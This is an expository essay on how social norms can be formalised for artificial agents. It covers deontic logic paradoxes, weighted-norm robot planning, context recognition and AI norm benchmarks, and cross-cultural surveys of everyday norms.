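He ought to go, because he goes in the best of the four outcomes. If he goes, the better outcome is the one in which he tells them, so O(t/g) is true. If he stays at home, the better outcome is the one in which he says nothing, so O(¬t/¬g) is true. Chisholm's sentences can all be true together, and none follows from the others.

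To work out what Jones ought to do now, we need to infer a plain duty from his conditional duties. If we may always do this when the condition holds, he ought to say nothing, since he isn't going. But if we may also do it whenever the condition is obligatory, he ought to tell them he is coming, and the contradiction returns. We therefore have to restrict at least one of these inferences.

In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a system that distinguishes actual from ideal obligations. A conditional duty becomes an actual duty once the decisions of the people involved have settled that its condition holds. If a man has firmly decided to stay at home instead of helping his neighbours, he ideally ought to go and tell them he is coming, but actually ought to say nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is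 unclear which kind of obligation should guide him, since he cannot fulfil both. It suggests that the two duties differ only in when they are in force.

Attaching times to obligations works well for the encyclopedia's version of the paradox, where someone promises to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if she fails to. It helps less with Jones, who would have to tell his neighbours before he set out, while he could still go. Whether he should tell them then depends on whether his unwillingness to go counts as a fixed fact or something he ought to change. The modeller has to answer that moral question before the logic can be used to work out what Jones should do.

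### Rules that give way

Many norms also have exceptions. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2023) describes paramedics who enter a library to treat someone and need not be silent. A modeller can handle this with defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. "Visitors must be silent" is the general rule, and "paramedics treating a patient may speak" defeats it because it is more specific. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but here adding the fact that a visitor is a paramedic treating a patient removes the conclusion that she must be silent.

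*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a module called the Normative Supervisor, which uses conclusions from a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to restrict what a learning agent does.

Defeasible rules alone do not solve Chisholm's paradox, because an exception and a contrary-to-duty obligation have different effects. "Say nothing if you are not going" is more specific than "tell them you are coming", but it is not an exception to it. Suppose customers must pay before they leave a shop. The rule "if the fire alarm rings, leave at once" is an exception. It suspends the duty to pay first, so a customer who runs out has done nothing wrong. The rule "if you have left without paying, go back and pay" is a contrary-to-duty obligation. It tells customers who left without such an excuse what to do next, but they are still at fault. A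 program that treated both rules as exceptions would wrongly classify a shoplifter as blameless. Both have the form "if this, then that", so the modeller has to record which kind each rule is.

Preferring the more specific rule also doesn't help when neither rule is more specific. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) distinguishes three ways norms can conflict. In a direct conflict, they cover exactly the same cases, as when one person forbids eating in the library and another allows it. In an indirect conflict, one norm's cases all fall within the other's, as with the paramedics. In an intersecting conflict, the cases only overlap. "Don't talk in the library" and "answer people who ask you for directions" conflict when someone asks for directions in a library, but each also covers many cases the other doesn't. Olson's calculus is meant to infer which norms a speaker believes from what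 she says, and some of its results depend on the order in which she stated the norms.

### Degrees of demand

Norms can demand or forbid an act more or less strongly, but a statement using the operator O is either true or false. Malle and colleagues propose a graded operator, 𝔻. They first consider writing a norm as C → 𝔻(A), meaning that act A has a certain deontic status in context C. Partly because of the problems Chisholm raised, they prefer 𝔻(A, C), which relates the act directly to the context, much as dyadic logic does. 𝔻 takes a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted or optional, and 1 prescribed. In a given library, silence might score 0.9 and eating a sandwich 0.2.

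Malle and colleagues support the idea that prescriptions and prohibitions come in degrees with preliminary research on English phrases. People largely agreed on how to order terms of prescription, from "suggested" to "required", and terms of prohibition, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal that adds a confidence interval around a norm's value to represent how prevalent the norm is.

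There is a good argument for putting "optional" at 0.5. Requiring an act means forbidding its omission, so the scores for an act and its omission should add up to 1. If an act scores 0.8, for example, omitting it should score 0.2. An act is optional when the group demands neither the act nor its omission, so both have the same score, which must be 0.5.

This argument fixes the middle of the scale but not the distances between scores. People agree that "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden", but scores of 0.4 and 0 fit that order as well as 0.1 and 0 do. Nor does the order show that the step from 0.5 to 0.75 is as large as the step from 0.75 to 1. This is a problem for programs that average or add the scores, though not for those that only rank norms.

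A score of 0.5 can also hide a disagreement. If half a group thinks that guests must take off their shoes and the other half thinks they must not, the average is 0.5, the same as in a group where nobody cares. A standard statistical confidence interval does not reveal the difference. With 1,000 respondents split evenly between 0 and 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53, because the sample is large enough to estimate the average precisely. To tell whether a group is divided, a modeller needs the spread of people's answers.

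A single point at the middle of the scale, 0.5, also leaves little room for permission. In standard deontic logic, whatever is required is also permitted, so permission covers much more than the midpoint. Malle and colleagues list graded terms for permissions between those for prescriptions and prohibitions. Some optional acts also earn praise, such as giving a stranger your umbrella. If nobody demands this, it scores 0.5, the same as a neutral act like scratching your nose. The scale measures how strongly a group demands an act, so a modeller who also wants to predict praise needs a second measure.

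### Weighing one norm against another

Graded norms suggest a way to settle conflicts, which is to break whichever norm matters less. Kasenberg and Scheutz turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. They gave the robot up to four norms, each with a weight that they chose themselves:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
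| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes how events unfold with operators for "always", "at some future time" and "until". For example, "always: not damaged" expresses the third norm. At each time step the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one incurs a penalty equal to its weight. The algorithm multiplies penalties by 0.99 for each step of delay, so later ones count slightly less. The robot chooses the actions with the lowest expected total penalty.

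In one scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot takes three steps to evaporate. Waiting suspends the cleaning norm for those three steps, for a total penalty of about 2.97 (1 + 0.99 + 0.9801). Vacuuming up the water would violate the norm against damage, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits and meanwhile cleans up any mess in the other room.

In another, there is broken glass on the floor and the person is on the phone in the next room. The robot has three main options:

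| Option | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Leave the glass for one step without a warning | 5,001 |
| Vacuum up the glass | 200 |
| Warn the person, then leave the glass for good | 103.96 |

The first figure is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 × 0.125, since the person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. The last figure is the sum of two penalties. The robot needs one step to reach the person, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the floor dirty forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

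These decisions seem sensible but depend on details that have little to do with anyone's norms. If the discount were 0.999 instead of 0.99, a permanently dirty floor would carry a penalty of 1,000. Warning the person and leaving the glass would then carry a total penalty of about 1,004, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. With the original discount, the penalty for dirt can never exceed 100, so no amount of dirt could justify the damage. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less at all.

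The weights are just as hard to justify. Malle and colleagues recommend this kind of algorithm for agents that represent graded demand, but scores between 0 and 1 do not translate directly into weights between 1 and 40,000. People might rate "do not injure anyone" at 1 and "keep the floor clean" at 0.8 without saying how many dirty floors equal one injury, and many would refuse the comparison. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention, as possible future work, strict priority orderings in which no number of lesser breaches could outweigh a more important one. Their four scenarios show that the method can produce reasonable behaviour when its designers choose the weights. They did not test whether it reproduces how a community settles conflicts, since they did not compare the robot's choices with people's judgments.

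The method also requires a great deal of computation. At each step the robot can keep or suspend each norm, so four norms give 16 combinations and 30 give more than a billion. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms. It also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome of every action.

Temporal logic also has limits. A formula such as "always: not damaged" describes a course of events, and the algorithm treats every formula as obligatory. The logic has no way to express "may", so a permission that creates an exception has to be written into the formula for the norm it restricts. Neufeld argues in a doctoral thesis that these limits prevent even powerful learning methods based on temporal logic from producing agents that fully comply with norms.

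### A grammar of institutions

Logicians usually start with norms that someone has already expressed in clear sentences. Political scientists who study fishing villages or irrigation systems have to get those sentences out of interviews, minutes and regulations. For this purpose, Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published *A Grammar of Institutions* in 1995. They divide a statement about what people do or should do into up to five parts, known by the initials ADICO:

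| Slot | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the statement applies to | Borrowers |
| Deontic | Must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | The action or outcome | return their books |
| Conditions | When, where and how it applies | by the due date, |
| Or else | The agreed sanction for a breach | or else pay a fine. |

A statement with all five parts is a rule. A statement without the "Or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the "Deontic" is a shared strategy, such as "borrowers return their books by the due date". Crawford and Ostrom's norms therefore have no agreed sanction, whereas Axelrod and Coleman made sanctions part of the definition. A group may still frown on people who break an ADICO norm. Crawford and Ostrom represent such reactions, along with guilt and pride, as additions to or subtractions from a person's payoffs.

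The slots make it easier to compare statements and notice what they leave out. The robot's norms, for example, have no Attributes, since they apply only to the robot, and no Or else, though their weights serve part of the same purpose. The grammar itself has no slot for how strongly a group demands something or how many people comply, so a rule that everyone ignores is written the same way as one that everyone obeys.

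A norm's conditions are the hardest part to formalise. When people state a norm, they rarely list the circumstances in which it applies, because their listeners already know most of them. Malle and colleagues write that instructions always leave both the context and the action underspecified. For example, even an agent that recognises a library cannot learn from a sign reading "Silence" that paramedics are exempt.

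### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Perhaps the best-known objection to written rules comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases, a feature of language Hart called open texture. Better drafting cannot remove the fringe, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything and have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee.

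An ambulance raises a different problem. It is clearly a vehicle, yet hardly anyone would want the rule to keep it out. The modeller could add "except ambulances", but then has to deal with fire engines, a gardener's lorry and an ambulance whose crew is only looking for a shortcut. The number of possible situations grows quickly, since twenty circumstances that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations.

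Arnold and Scheutz find the same difficulty throughout everyday life. A driver should wait at a red light, but not if the light is broken and never changes, or if a police officer waves her on. People can also follow a rule too literally. If a plate of biscuits has a sign reading "Take one", a host who lets a colleague take one and then carries off the plate has technically obeyed the sign. A shopper who brings twelve giant cases of bottles to the "12 items or less" till has also technically complied. Both miss what Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of the norm, the often unstated understanding of what it is for and when it matters.

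Adding qualifications to a rule is unlikely to capture its spirit. More precision can make things worse, as when someone defines the boundary between a shop and the street in inches. One sketch of a rule for giving directions uses a default clause instead. Under this rule, you ought to tell someone the way if they ask, you know the answer and the context is normal. The context is abnormal if, for example, the person asking is a robber on the run or the conversation takes place in a theatre where nobody may speak aloud.

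The clause keeps the rule short, but the word "normal" stands for everything the modeller could not list. Someone, or some other program, still has to decide whether a context is normal. Arnold and Scheutz divide the task of learning a norm into four parts: recognising its context, representing the norms that apply there, choosing which to follow when they conflict, and finding the best action within those limits. They regard only the last as solved. The unsolved work includes using a norm's purpose to work out what exceptions it should have.

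### Rules as defaults

One reply to this objection is that rules don't need to be complete, since people and courts get by with incomplete ones. Hart thought that most cases fall within a rule's settled core, and that judges must use discretion in the rest. On this view, a written norm only has to be a good default that people can correct when it fails. Defeasible logic suits this because a modeller can add a more specific rule for ambulances without rewriting the rule about vehicles. Norms also change, which is another reason to keep rules easy to revise. In the preprint *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) criticise earlier work on planning with norms for ignoring this.

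The reply answers the demand for a complete list of exceptions. It also gives written rules an advantage over trained habits, because people can identify what is wrong with a rule and change it. Arnold and Scheutz value explicit norms for this reason, though they think rules alone will not be enough.

How well default rules with added exceptions work depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone reports it. A default that is right 99% of the time still fails about ten times a day if a robot applies it 1,000 times a day. When a robot clears away a plate too soon, the diner complains and someone can add an exception. But Arnold and Scheutz also describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh whose first error could have been fatal. It stopped on the dropped kerb at a crossing when the lights were about to change, blocking a person in a wheelchair who was trying to get off the road. They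 also observe that people seldom openly reprimand someone who follows only the letter of a norm. Instead they roll their eyes, shake their heads or quietly stop trusting that person, and a program that updates its rules only when someone objects would miss most of these reactions.

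## How the situation decides which norm applies

According to Malle and colleagues, the context in which a norm applies includes the place, the time, the type of event, who is present in which role, and the agent's own role, among other things.

During an examination in a school hall, for example, candidates may not talk. They may talk in the corridor, because the place is different, and in the hall before the examination starts, because the time is different. If there is a dance in the hall on Saturday, everyone may talk, because the event is different. During the examination, a candidate may answer an examiner who asks for her name, because of his role. He may also announce that ten minutes remain, because the rule of silence does not bind examiners.

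### Fifteen behaviours in fifteen situations

Context matters more if the acceptability of many acts depends on where people do them, and if people agree about what is proper. Price and Bouffard collected evidence on both points in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (1974). They had 52 undergraduates judge how appropriate each of 15 behaviours would be in each of 15 situations, for a total of 225 judgments per student. The behaviours, which included talking, eating, kissing, belching, fighting and sleeping, came from diaries that a group of students kept for a day, according to *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023).

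The ratings varied mainly between behaviours and between situations, not between raters. Eating scored well above shouting on average, and some situations allowed much more than others, a difference that Price and Bouffard called situational constraint. But a substantial part of the variation came from particular pairings of behaviour and situation, which statisticians call an interaction. Some invented ratings show why this matters to a modeller:

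| | Library | Party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Dancing | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6 | 5.25 |

A model that used only the averages would start from the overall average of 5.25, add 0.25 because the act is reading and subtract 0.75 because the place is a library. It would predict 4.75 for reading in the library and 4.25 for dancing there. The real ratings are 8 and 1. A list of good and bad acts can't predict these ratings, even combined with a list of strict and relaxed places, because neither list shows which acts are appropriate in which places.

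The pairings have some order. Another study from 1974, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations and the Problem of Behavior-Environment Congruence*, sorted situations into four clusters by which behaviours suited them, and behaviours into four clusters by which situations they suited. Certain clusters of behaviour were appropriate only in certain clusters of situations. A model might therefore capture much of the pattern with a table of 16 entries instead of 225.

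The researchers' choice of what to include in the grid affects how much of the variation comes from each source. If they had left out fighting and other extreme acts, the differences between behaviours would have been smaller and those between raters relatively larger. The raters were all American students, so their agreement is not evidence that people elsewhere would agree with them. Surveys in many societies are needed to find that out.

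### Norms that people name for one scene only

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) reports that when people stated the norms for eight everyday scenes, 95% of the prescribed actions and 84% of the permitted ones came up for only one scene. A hundred people each looked at four pictures of scenes such as a library, a jogging path or a boardroom, and typed what one is allowed to do there, not allowed to do, or supposed to do. The researchers kept the seven most common answers of each kind for each scene, so the percentages represent about 53 of 56 prescriptions and 47 of 56 permissions.

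So a program that carried one list of prescriptions from scene to scene could reuse hardly any of those that people think of first. But people who look at a picture of a library write down what is special about libraries. They are unlikely to mention norms that also hold in a boardroom, such as keeping one's clothes on, so the figure does not show that 95% of norms hold in only one scene.

A second experiment by the same researchers shows how naming a norm differs from accepting it. They gave 360 people lists of actions and asked whether each was permitted, prescribed or prohibited in a scene. Everyone who judged reading in the library said it was permitted, as did 93% of those who judged it in the boardroom. For listening, the figures were 96% in the library and 100% in the boardroom. Judgments of other actions depended on the scene. Talking was permitted by 42% in the library and 100% in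 the boardroom, and walking by 91% in the library and 32% in the boardroom.

The 95% figure also depends on the choice of scenes. If they had included both a cinema and a theatre, "be quiet" would probably have come up for both. The figure depends on wording too, since "return your books" and "put the weights back" could count as two norms or as one norm about putting things back.

### Classify the scene, or react to its parts

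Malle and colleagues describe two ways in which an agent could work out from what it perceives which norms apply. In the first, it gathers features until one type of context is likely enough, and then loads all the norms stored for that context. In the second, each feature, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, activates its own norms, and the agent never decides what kind of scene it is in. This works if the features that belong together usually occur together.

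Suppose some librarians hold a farewell party in their reading room after closing time. There are bookshelves, a sign asking for silence, a cake, a colleague giving a speech and somebody's phone on a table. A guest's possible actions come out as follows:

| Action | Scene classified as a library | Scene classified as a party | Each feature calls up its own norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat some cake | No | Yes | Cake: yes; books: no |
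| Chat during the speech | No | Yes | No |
| Applaud the speech | No | Yes | Speech: yes; sign: no |
| Pick up the phone | No norm loaded | No norm loaded | No |

At a party held in a library after closing time, an agent that classifies the scene as a library misjudges both the cake and the applause because of that one mistake. If it classifies the scene as a party, it gets both right but talks through the speech. Under either classification, it knows not to handle other people's phones only if someone has stored that norm under every type of scene. An agent that reacts to individual features of the scene leaves the phone alone and keeps quiet during the speech, but it cannot switch a norm off. The library's sign still triggers the norm of silence, even though closing time has suspended the library's rules, so the agent faces a conflict that no guest would notice.

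People probably classify typical scenes. *The search for predictable settings* (1985) found evidence in people's memories that they have prototypes of situations. The more typical a setting was, the more people agreed about what they would do there. They may agree less about a party in a library, which is neither a typical party nor a typical library scene.

Malle and colleagues suggest that the two methods can also correct each other. The cake and the speech activate a few party norms, which makes "party" a better guess. The agent then looks for confirming evidence, such as guests holding glasses. This relies on context-specific norms. The norm about phones wouldn't help identify a party, since it holds nearly everywhere.

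### Unsure of the norm and unsure of the place

An agent may be unsure whether a norm holds in a library or whether it is in a library at all. Sarathy and colleagues represent the first kind of uncertainty by giving each norm an interval instead of a single score, using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. The lower number, called belief, is the weight of evidence that supports the norm. The upper number, called plausibility, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them is the weight of evidence that neither supports nor opposes the norm.

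In one example, "in the library, be quiet" has strong support, with an interval of [0.9, 1]. "In the library, talking is forbidden" has [0.3, 0.6] because there is little evidence for or against it. Intervals also distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly split evidence, while a single score of 0.5 could mean either. An agent that has seen nothing starts from [0, 1]. If it then watches a community that is evenly split, its interval narrows to around 0.5.

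After each observation, the agent updates both ends of its interval by taking a weighted average of the old value and the new evidence. Suppose new evidence has a weight of 0.1, and the agent wants to know whether talking is permitted. A person who treats talking as permitted counts as 1 for both ends, which moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. If the next person treats it as not permitted, that counts as 0 for both ends, and the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. Each clear observation narrows the interval by a tenth of its current width.

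Sarathy and colleagues then used the survey answers to simulate two agents moving from the library into the boardroom. Agent 1 always knew where it was, while Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway and counted its observations there towards both rooms. For talking in the library, which 42% of respondents had said was permitted, Agent 1 ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64]. Agent 2 ended with [0.57, 0.78], which excludes 0.42.

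Agent 2's interval is also narrower, because that agent counted more observations. Its mistake about the place made it both wrong about the norm and more confident. These were single runs with a doorway designed to cause confusion, so they do not show how often this would happen. But they show that an interval measures how much evidence an agent has used, not whether that evidence came from the right situation. Someone must also supply the method's list of contexts in advance.

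### What machines recognise now

Vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, can now recognise many of the relations that define a context, such as which person in which role is doing what in which space. In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that recognising these relations was "currently out of reach", although machines had become much better at classifying objects. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on five norms, with several ways of keeping or breaking each. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 98.75% of questions correctly from text and 92.5% from images. The models did worse on metanorms.

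Scenes in which norms conflict are harder. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on videos from wearable cameras. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. The camera wearer could step in to help, keep her distance and offer encouragement, take another route, or go to dry ground and let her companion hold on to her. The last answer is correct because it offers help without a second person getting stuck. A model has to choose both the best action and the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 53.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

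Rezaei and colleagues found that more than 70% of the models' mistakes were errors in reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% were errors of perception. By that count, the obstacle Malle and colleagues described in 2019 is no longer the main one.

The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks. Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the video, which makes the test harder for models. People outside the project also often reject the official answers. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked a sample and found that the answers tended to neglect safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer was to rake up the clippings, but NoRA's annotators thought the person should finish the strip.

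Li and colleagues asked models to propose their own actions, because agents in real life are not given a list of options. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the facts, reasons and reasonable actions that annotators had listed for 190 clips. GPT-5.2 scored 0.42 for facts and 0.37 for actions, and most of the other models had a larger drop from facts to actions. The low scores do not mean that the models behaved badly, because there are often several reasonable things to do and the annotators cannot have listed them all. Three people who answered for 30 of the clips averaged only 0.26 for their chosen action, though Li and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the models' results.

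Models seem to get the agent's own role wrong by confusing what someone is doing in a video with what the camera wearer ought to do next. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an option describing an action visible in the scene to 543 of the *EgoNormia* questions. Models often chose this option and their accuracy fell, whereas adding an unrelated action did not have this effect. In the examination hall, a candidate making the same mistake would announce the time because she had heard the examiner do it.

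NormBank (Ziems and colleagues, 2023) holds about 150,000 norms, together with conditions such as the setting and people's roles. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it improves models' behavior. Three models were each given a first-person view of 550 simulated scenes and an ordinary goal. A model could reach the goal by either following or breaking a norm that the instructions did not mention, for example by using a pedestrian crossing or walking straight across the road. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They never washed a dish after using it unless the instructions mentioned norms.

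Zhao and colleagues then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of help:

| What the model received besides the scene and the goal | Norm followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 24.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.1% |
| The norm that applied | 70.4% |

A description that did not mention any norm helped almost as much as the norm itself. The model had evidently learned most of these norms already, but needed help recognizing that the scene called for one. However, a person wrote each description and picked out the facts that mattered, which is a large part of the task. The poor result for NormBank may also be partly due to the search, because nobody checked whether the five norms it returned suited the scene.

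Even a written description of the situation is not always enough for a model to apply the right norm. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tested language models on everyday requests in which a social norm determines which object the speaker means. The models received a written description of the scene, but they performed inconsistently unless they also received the norms. A model may therefore miss either the relevant fact or the relevant norm, and fixing one problem will not necessarily help with the other.

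### When a reason changes sides

NormBank rests on the assumption that recording enough conditions will settle what to do. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on moral principles.

His argument starts from how reasons depend on the situation. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back to you. But if I then discover that you stole it from a library, the borrowing gives me no reason at all to return it to you, not even a weak or outweighed one. Some features can even count in favor of an act in one case and against it in another. The pleasure people will take in a concert is a reason to hold it, but the pleasure a crowd would take in a public execution makes the execution worse.

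Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A moral principle picks out a feature and claims that it always counts in the same direction.
2. Whether a feature counts, and in which direction, depends on what else is true of the case.
3. Nobody can set a limit in advance on what else might matter.
4. So no finite list of principles fixes the verdict in every case.

Dancy writes about moral reasons, but social norms provide similar examples. Eriksson and colleagues point out that shouting usually bothers the people nearby because it is loud, but is welcome when it warns them of a threat. When the shout is a warning, its loudness makes it useful.

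### Defaults and defeaters

The second step is hard to deny, but it does not lead to the conclusion by itself. The philosopher John Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), treats reasons as defaults, using a relative of the defeasible logic that lets paramedics speak in a library. Three such rules cover the shout:

- An act's loudness counts against it.
- If there is a danger that others have not noticed, the first rule does not apply.
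- If there is such a danger, the loudness of a warning counts in its favour.

Loudness now counts against an act in one case and in favour of it in another, and the list of rules is still finite. The second rule cancels the first rather than outweighing it. If the neighbours' sleep still counted against making noise, a woman who woke them because their house was on fire might owe them an apology, but nobody would expect one.

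Dancy accepts that some features count in a certain direction by default. The remaining dispute is over the third step, whether the exceptions to a default ever run out. A particularist would point out that the second and third rules have exceptions too, as the rule about vehicles in the park did. If the danger is a gunman who has not found the people hiding from him, nobody should shout, because the noise could lead him to them. If the gunman is an actor in a play, the ordinary rule of silence applies again.

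Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a different objection in 2000. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. They could not do this unless they had picked up some pattern. The objection shows that something finite produces people's judgments, but not that anyone could write the pattern down as a usable list of principles, since people might judge a new case by its similarity to many old ones.

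The 1974 ratings cannot settle how the situation decides which norm applies, even though the students agreed closely. Each question named only a behaviour and a situation. A student asked to rate shouting in a quiet place will assume an ordinary day, with no fire or gunman, so her rating covers only the default case and not the circumstances that would override it.

The results from *NormAct* are more relevant. Dancy emphasises seeing which features matter in the case at hand, and the model did far better once someone had pointed them out. It also did well when given the rule, which fits less well with thoroughgoing particularism. For a modeller, then, the defaults are the easier part. A few dozen would probably cover most of what happens in an examination hall. The failures would come when something unusual matters, such as a candidate who has stopped breathing, and nothing prompts the program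 to check for it.

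## How norms differ between societies

A program with good defaults for examination halls in one country might have the wrong ones for another. The 1974 ratings came only from American students, so they cannot be used to check this.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to judge the same 15 everyday behaviours in ten situations. They collected the answers for their Global Study of Everyday Norms between July 2023 and May 2024. The behaviours were talking, eating, laughing, crying, singing, resting, arguing, bargaining, flirting, kissing, cursing, shouting in anger, reading a newspaper, listening to music on headphones and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a job interview, a party, the cinema, work, a library, a restaurant, a bus, a city pavement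 and a public park.

This gives 150 situated behaviours. Each respondent rated a random selection of them on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 to 2.5. On average, 54 people in each society rated each situated behaviour, and their mean rating is the measure of that society's norm.

### Similar rankings everywhere

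Eriksson and colleagues found that societies largely agreed about which acts are more appropriate than others, and they conclude that everyday norms vary far more between situations than between societies. For example, someone who moves abroad will probably find that the norm about laughing at a funeral is the same as at home.

A survey of 90 societies found that they agree about familiar acts in familiar public places, but this does not show that their norms as a whole are alike. The survey had to use behaviours that people everywhere recognise, so it left out rules that only one society has. It did not cover forbidden foods or the proper length of an arrow, and societies probably differ most in norms of this kind.

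The results also leave out people's roles. Societies may agree that shouting on a bus is wrong but disagree about who may shout at whom. The questionnaire included five contexts describing the actor or the bystanders, such as the actor's gender, but the researchers are saving those results for a later report. The survey in Kuwait omitted kissing and flirting, and the Saudi survey omitted kissing, so the data may lack some of the strictest ratings.

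### Three concerns

The differences between societies are fairly small but follow a pattern. The study explains this pattern with moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on a few intuitive concerns. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. Societies differ in how much priority they give to protecting individuals over binding the group, and the study calls this priority individualistic morality.

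The measure used nine dilemmas in which someone has to violate one of two kinds of concern, for example by causing someone pain or being disloyal to their kin. Societies' scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

Moral foundations theory was designed for moral judgments, but hardly anyone would call reading a newspaper in a cinema immoral. Survey respondents therefore also chose what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of an act. They could answer that it was vulgar, was inconsiderate or lacked sense, that there was some other problem, or that nobody would disapprove. They generally associated kissing in a job interview with vulgarity, laughing out loud in a library with inconsiderateness, and reading a newspaper at the cinema with a lack of sense.

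The researchers expected more individualistic societies to be more permissive in general, because they value liberty. They expected these societies to mind vulgar acts less, because purity matters less to them, but inconsiderate acts more, because such acts harm people. They also expected these societies to mind senseless acts more, because people who rely less on traditional authorities seem more inclined to treat whatever is uncommon as wrong, and senseless acts tend to be uncommon.

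This explanation works only if people in different societies see the same problems in the same acts. To check, the researchers split the societies into a more individualistic half and a less individualistic half, then compared how often people in each half named each concern for the 150 situated behaviours. The correlations were .96 for vulgarity, .92 for inconsiderateness and .88 for lacking sense, where 1 would be a perfect match. But each half pools dozens of societies, so people in two particular societies could still see quite different problems in the same act.

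Some concerns depend on the situation much more than others. Only 9% of the variation in vulgarity depends on the situation rather than on the behaviour alone, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A program could therefore store vulgarity as a fixed property of each behaviour, but it would have to work out in each situation whether the behaviour is inconsiderate or senseless.

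Concerns about inconsiderateness and lack of sense also closely match the worldwide ratings. When a behaviour is rated above its own average in a given situation, these concerns tend to fall below their average for that behaviour, with a correlation of −.95. Part of this match arises because the researchers let respondents who saw nothing wrong with an act answer that nobody would disapprove, and each such answer lowers the share who named a concern. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that people consult these concerns when they judge an act.

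### One number for a society

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to 547,170 ratings from 71 societies, the sample they had committed to in advance. The part of the model that concerns cultural difference can be written as:

effect of a society's morality on a rating = M × (0.28 + 0.04V − 0.09I − 0.10I′ − 0.07S′)

M is the society's score for individualistic morality. V and I measure how vulgar and how inconsiderate the behaviour is in general, compared with the average behaviour. I′ and S′ measure how much more inconsiderate or senseless it is in this situation than in others. The full model also has terms for the concerns themselves and for each respondent's own morality, age and gender.

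For an act that is average in every respect, the bracket equals 0.28. Sweden's score is 3.2 points higher than Ethiopia's, so the model predicts that Swedes will rate the act about 0.9 points higher on a scale that spans 5 points. The bracket rises to 0.32 if the act is one unit above average in vulgarity, and falls to 0.09 but stays positive if it is one unit above average on both measures of inconsiderateness. Individualistic societies are therefore stricter about inconsiderate acts relative to their general permissiveness, but the model predicts lower ratings there only for acts well above average in inconsiderateness.

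The main findings held when the researchers controlled for national income and for how close societies are in geography and language. The second control matters because neighbouring societies may share a norm through their common history, and so not be independent evidence. When the researchers controlled for how often people thought each act occurred, the coefficient for senseless acts shrank from −0.07 to −0.01. This fits the idea that people object to senseless acts because those acts are rare.

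Simply asking people how much a concern matters to them, instead of estimating it statistically, would work fairly well for inconsiderateness. In societies where respondents said it mattered more, it also lowered their ratings more, with a correlation of .84. Asking would work less well for vulgarity and lacking sense, where the correlations were only .37 and .25.

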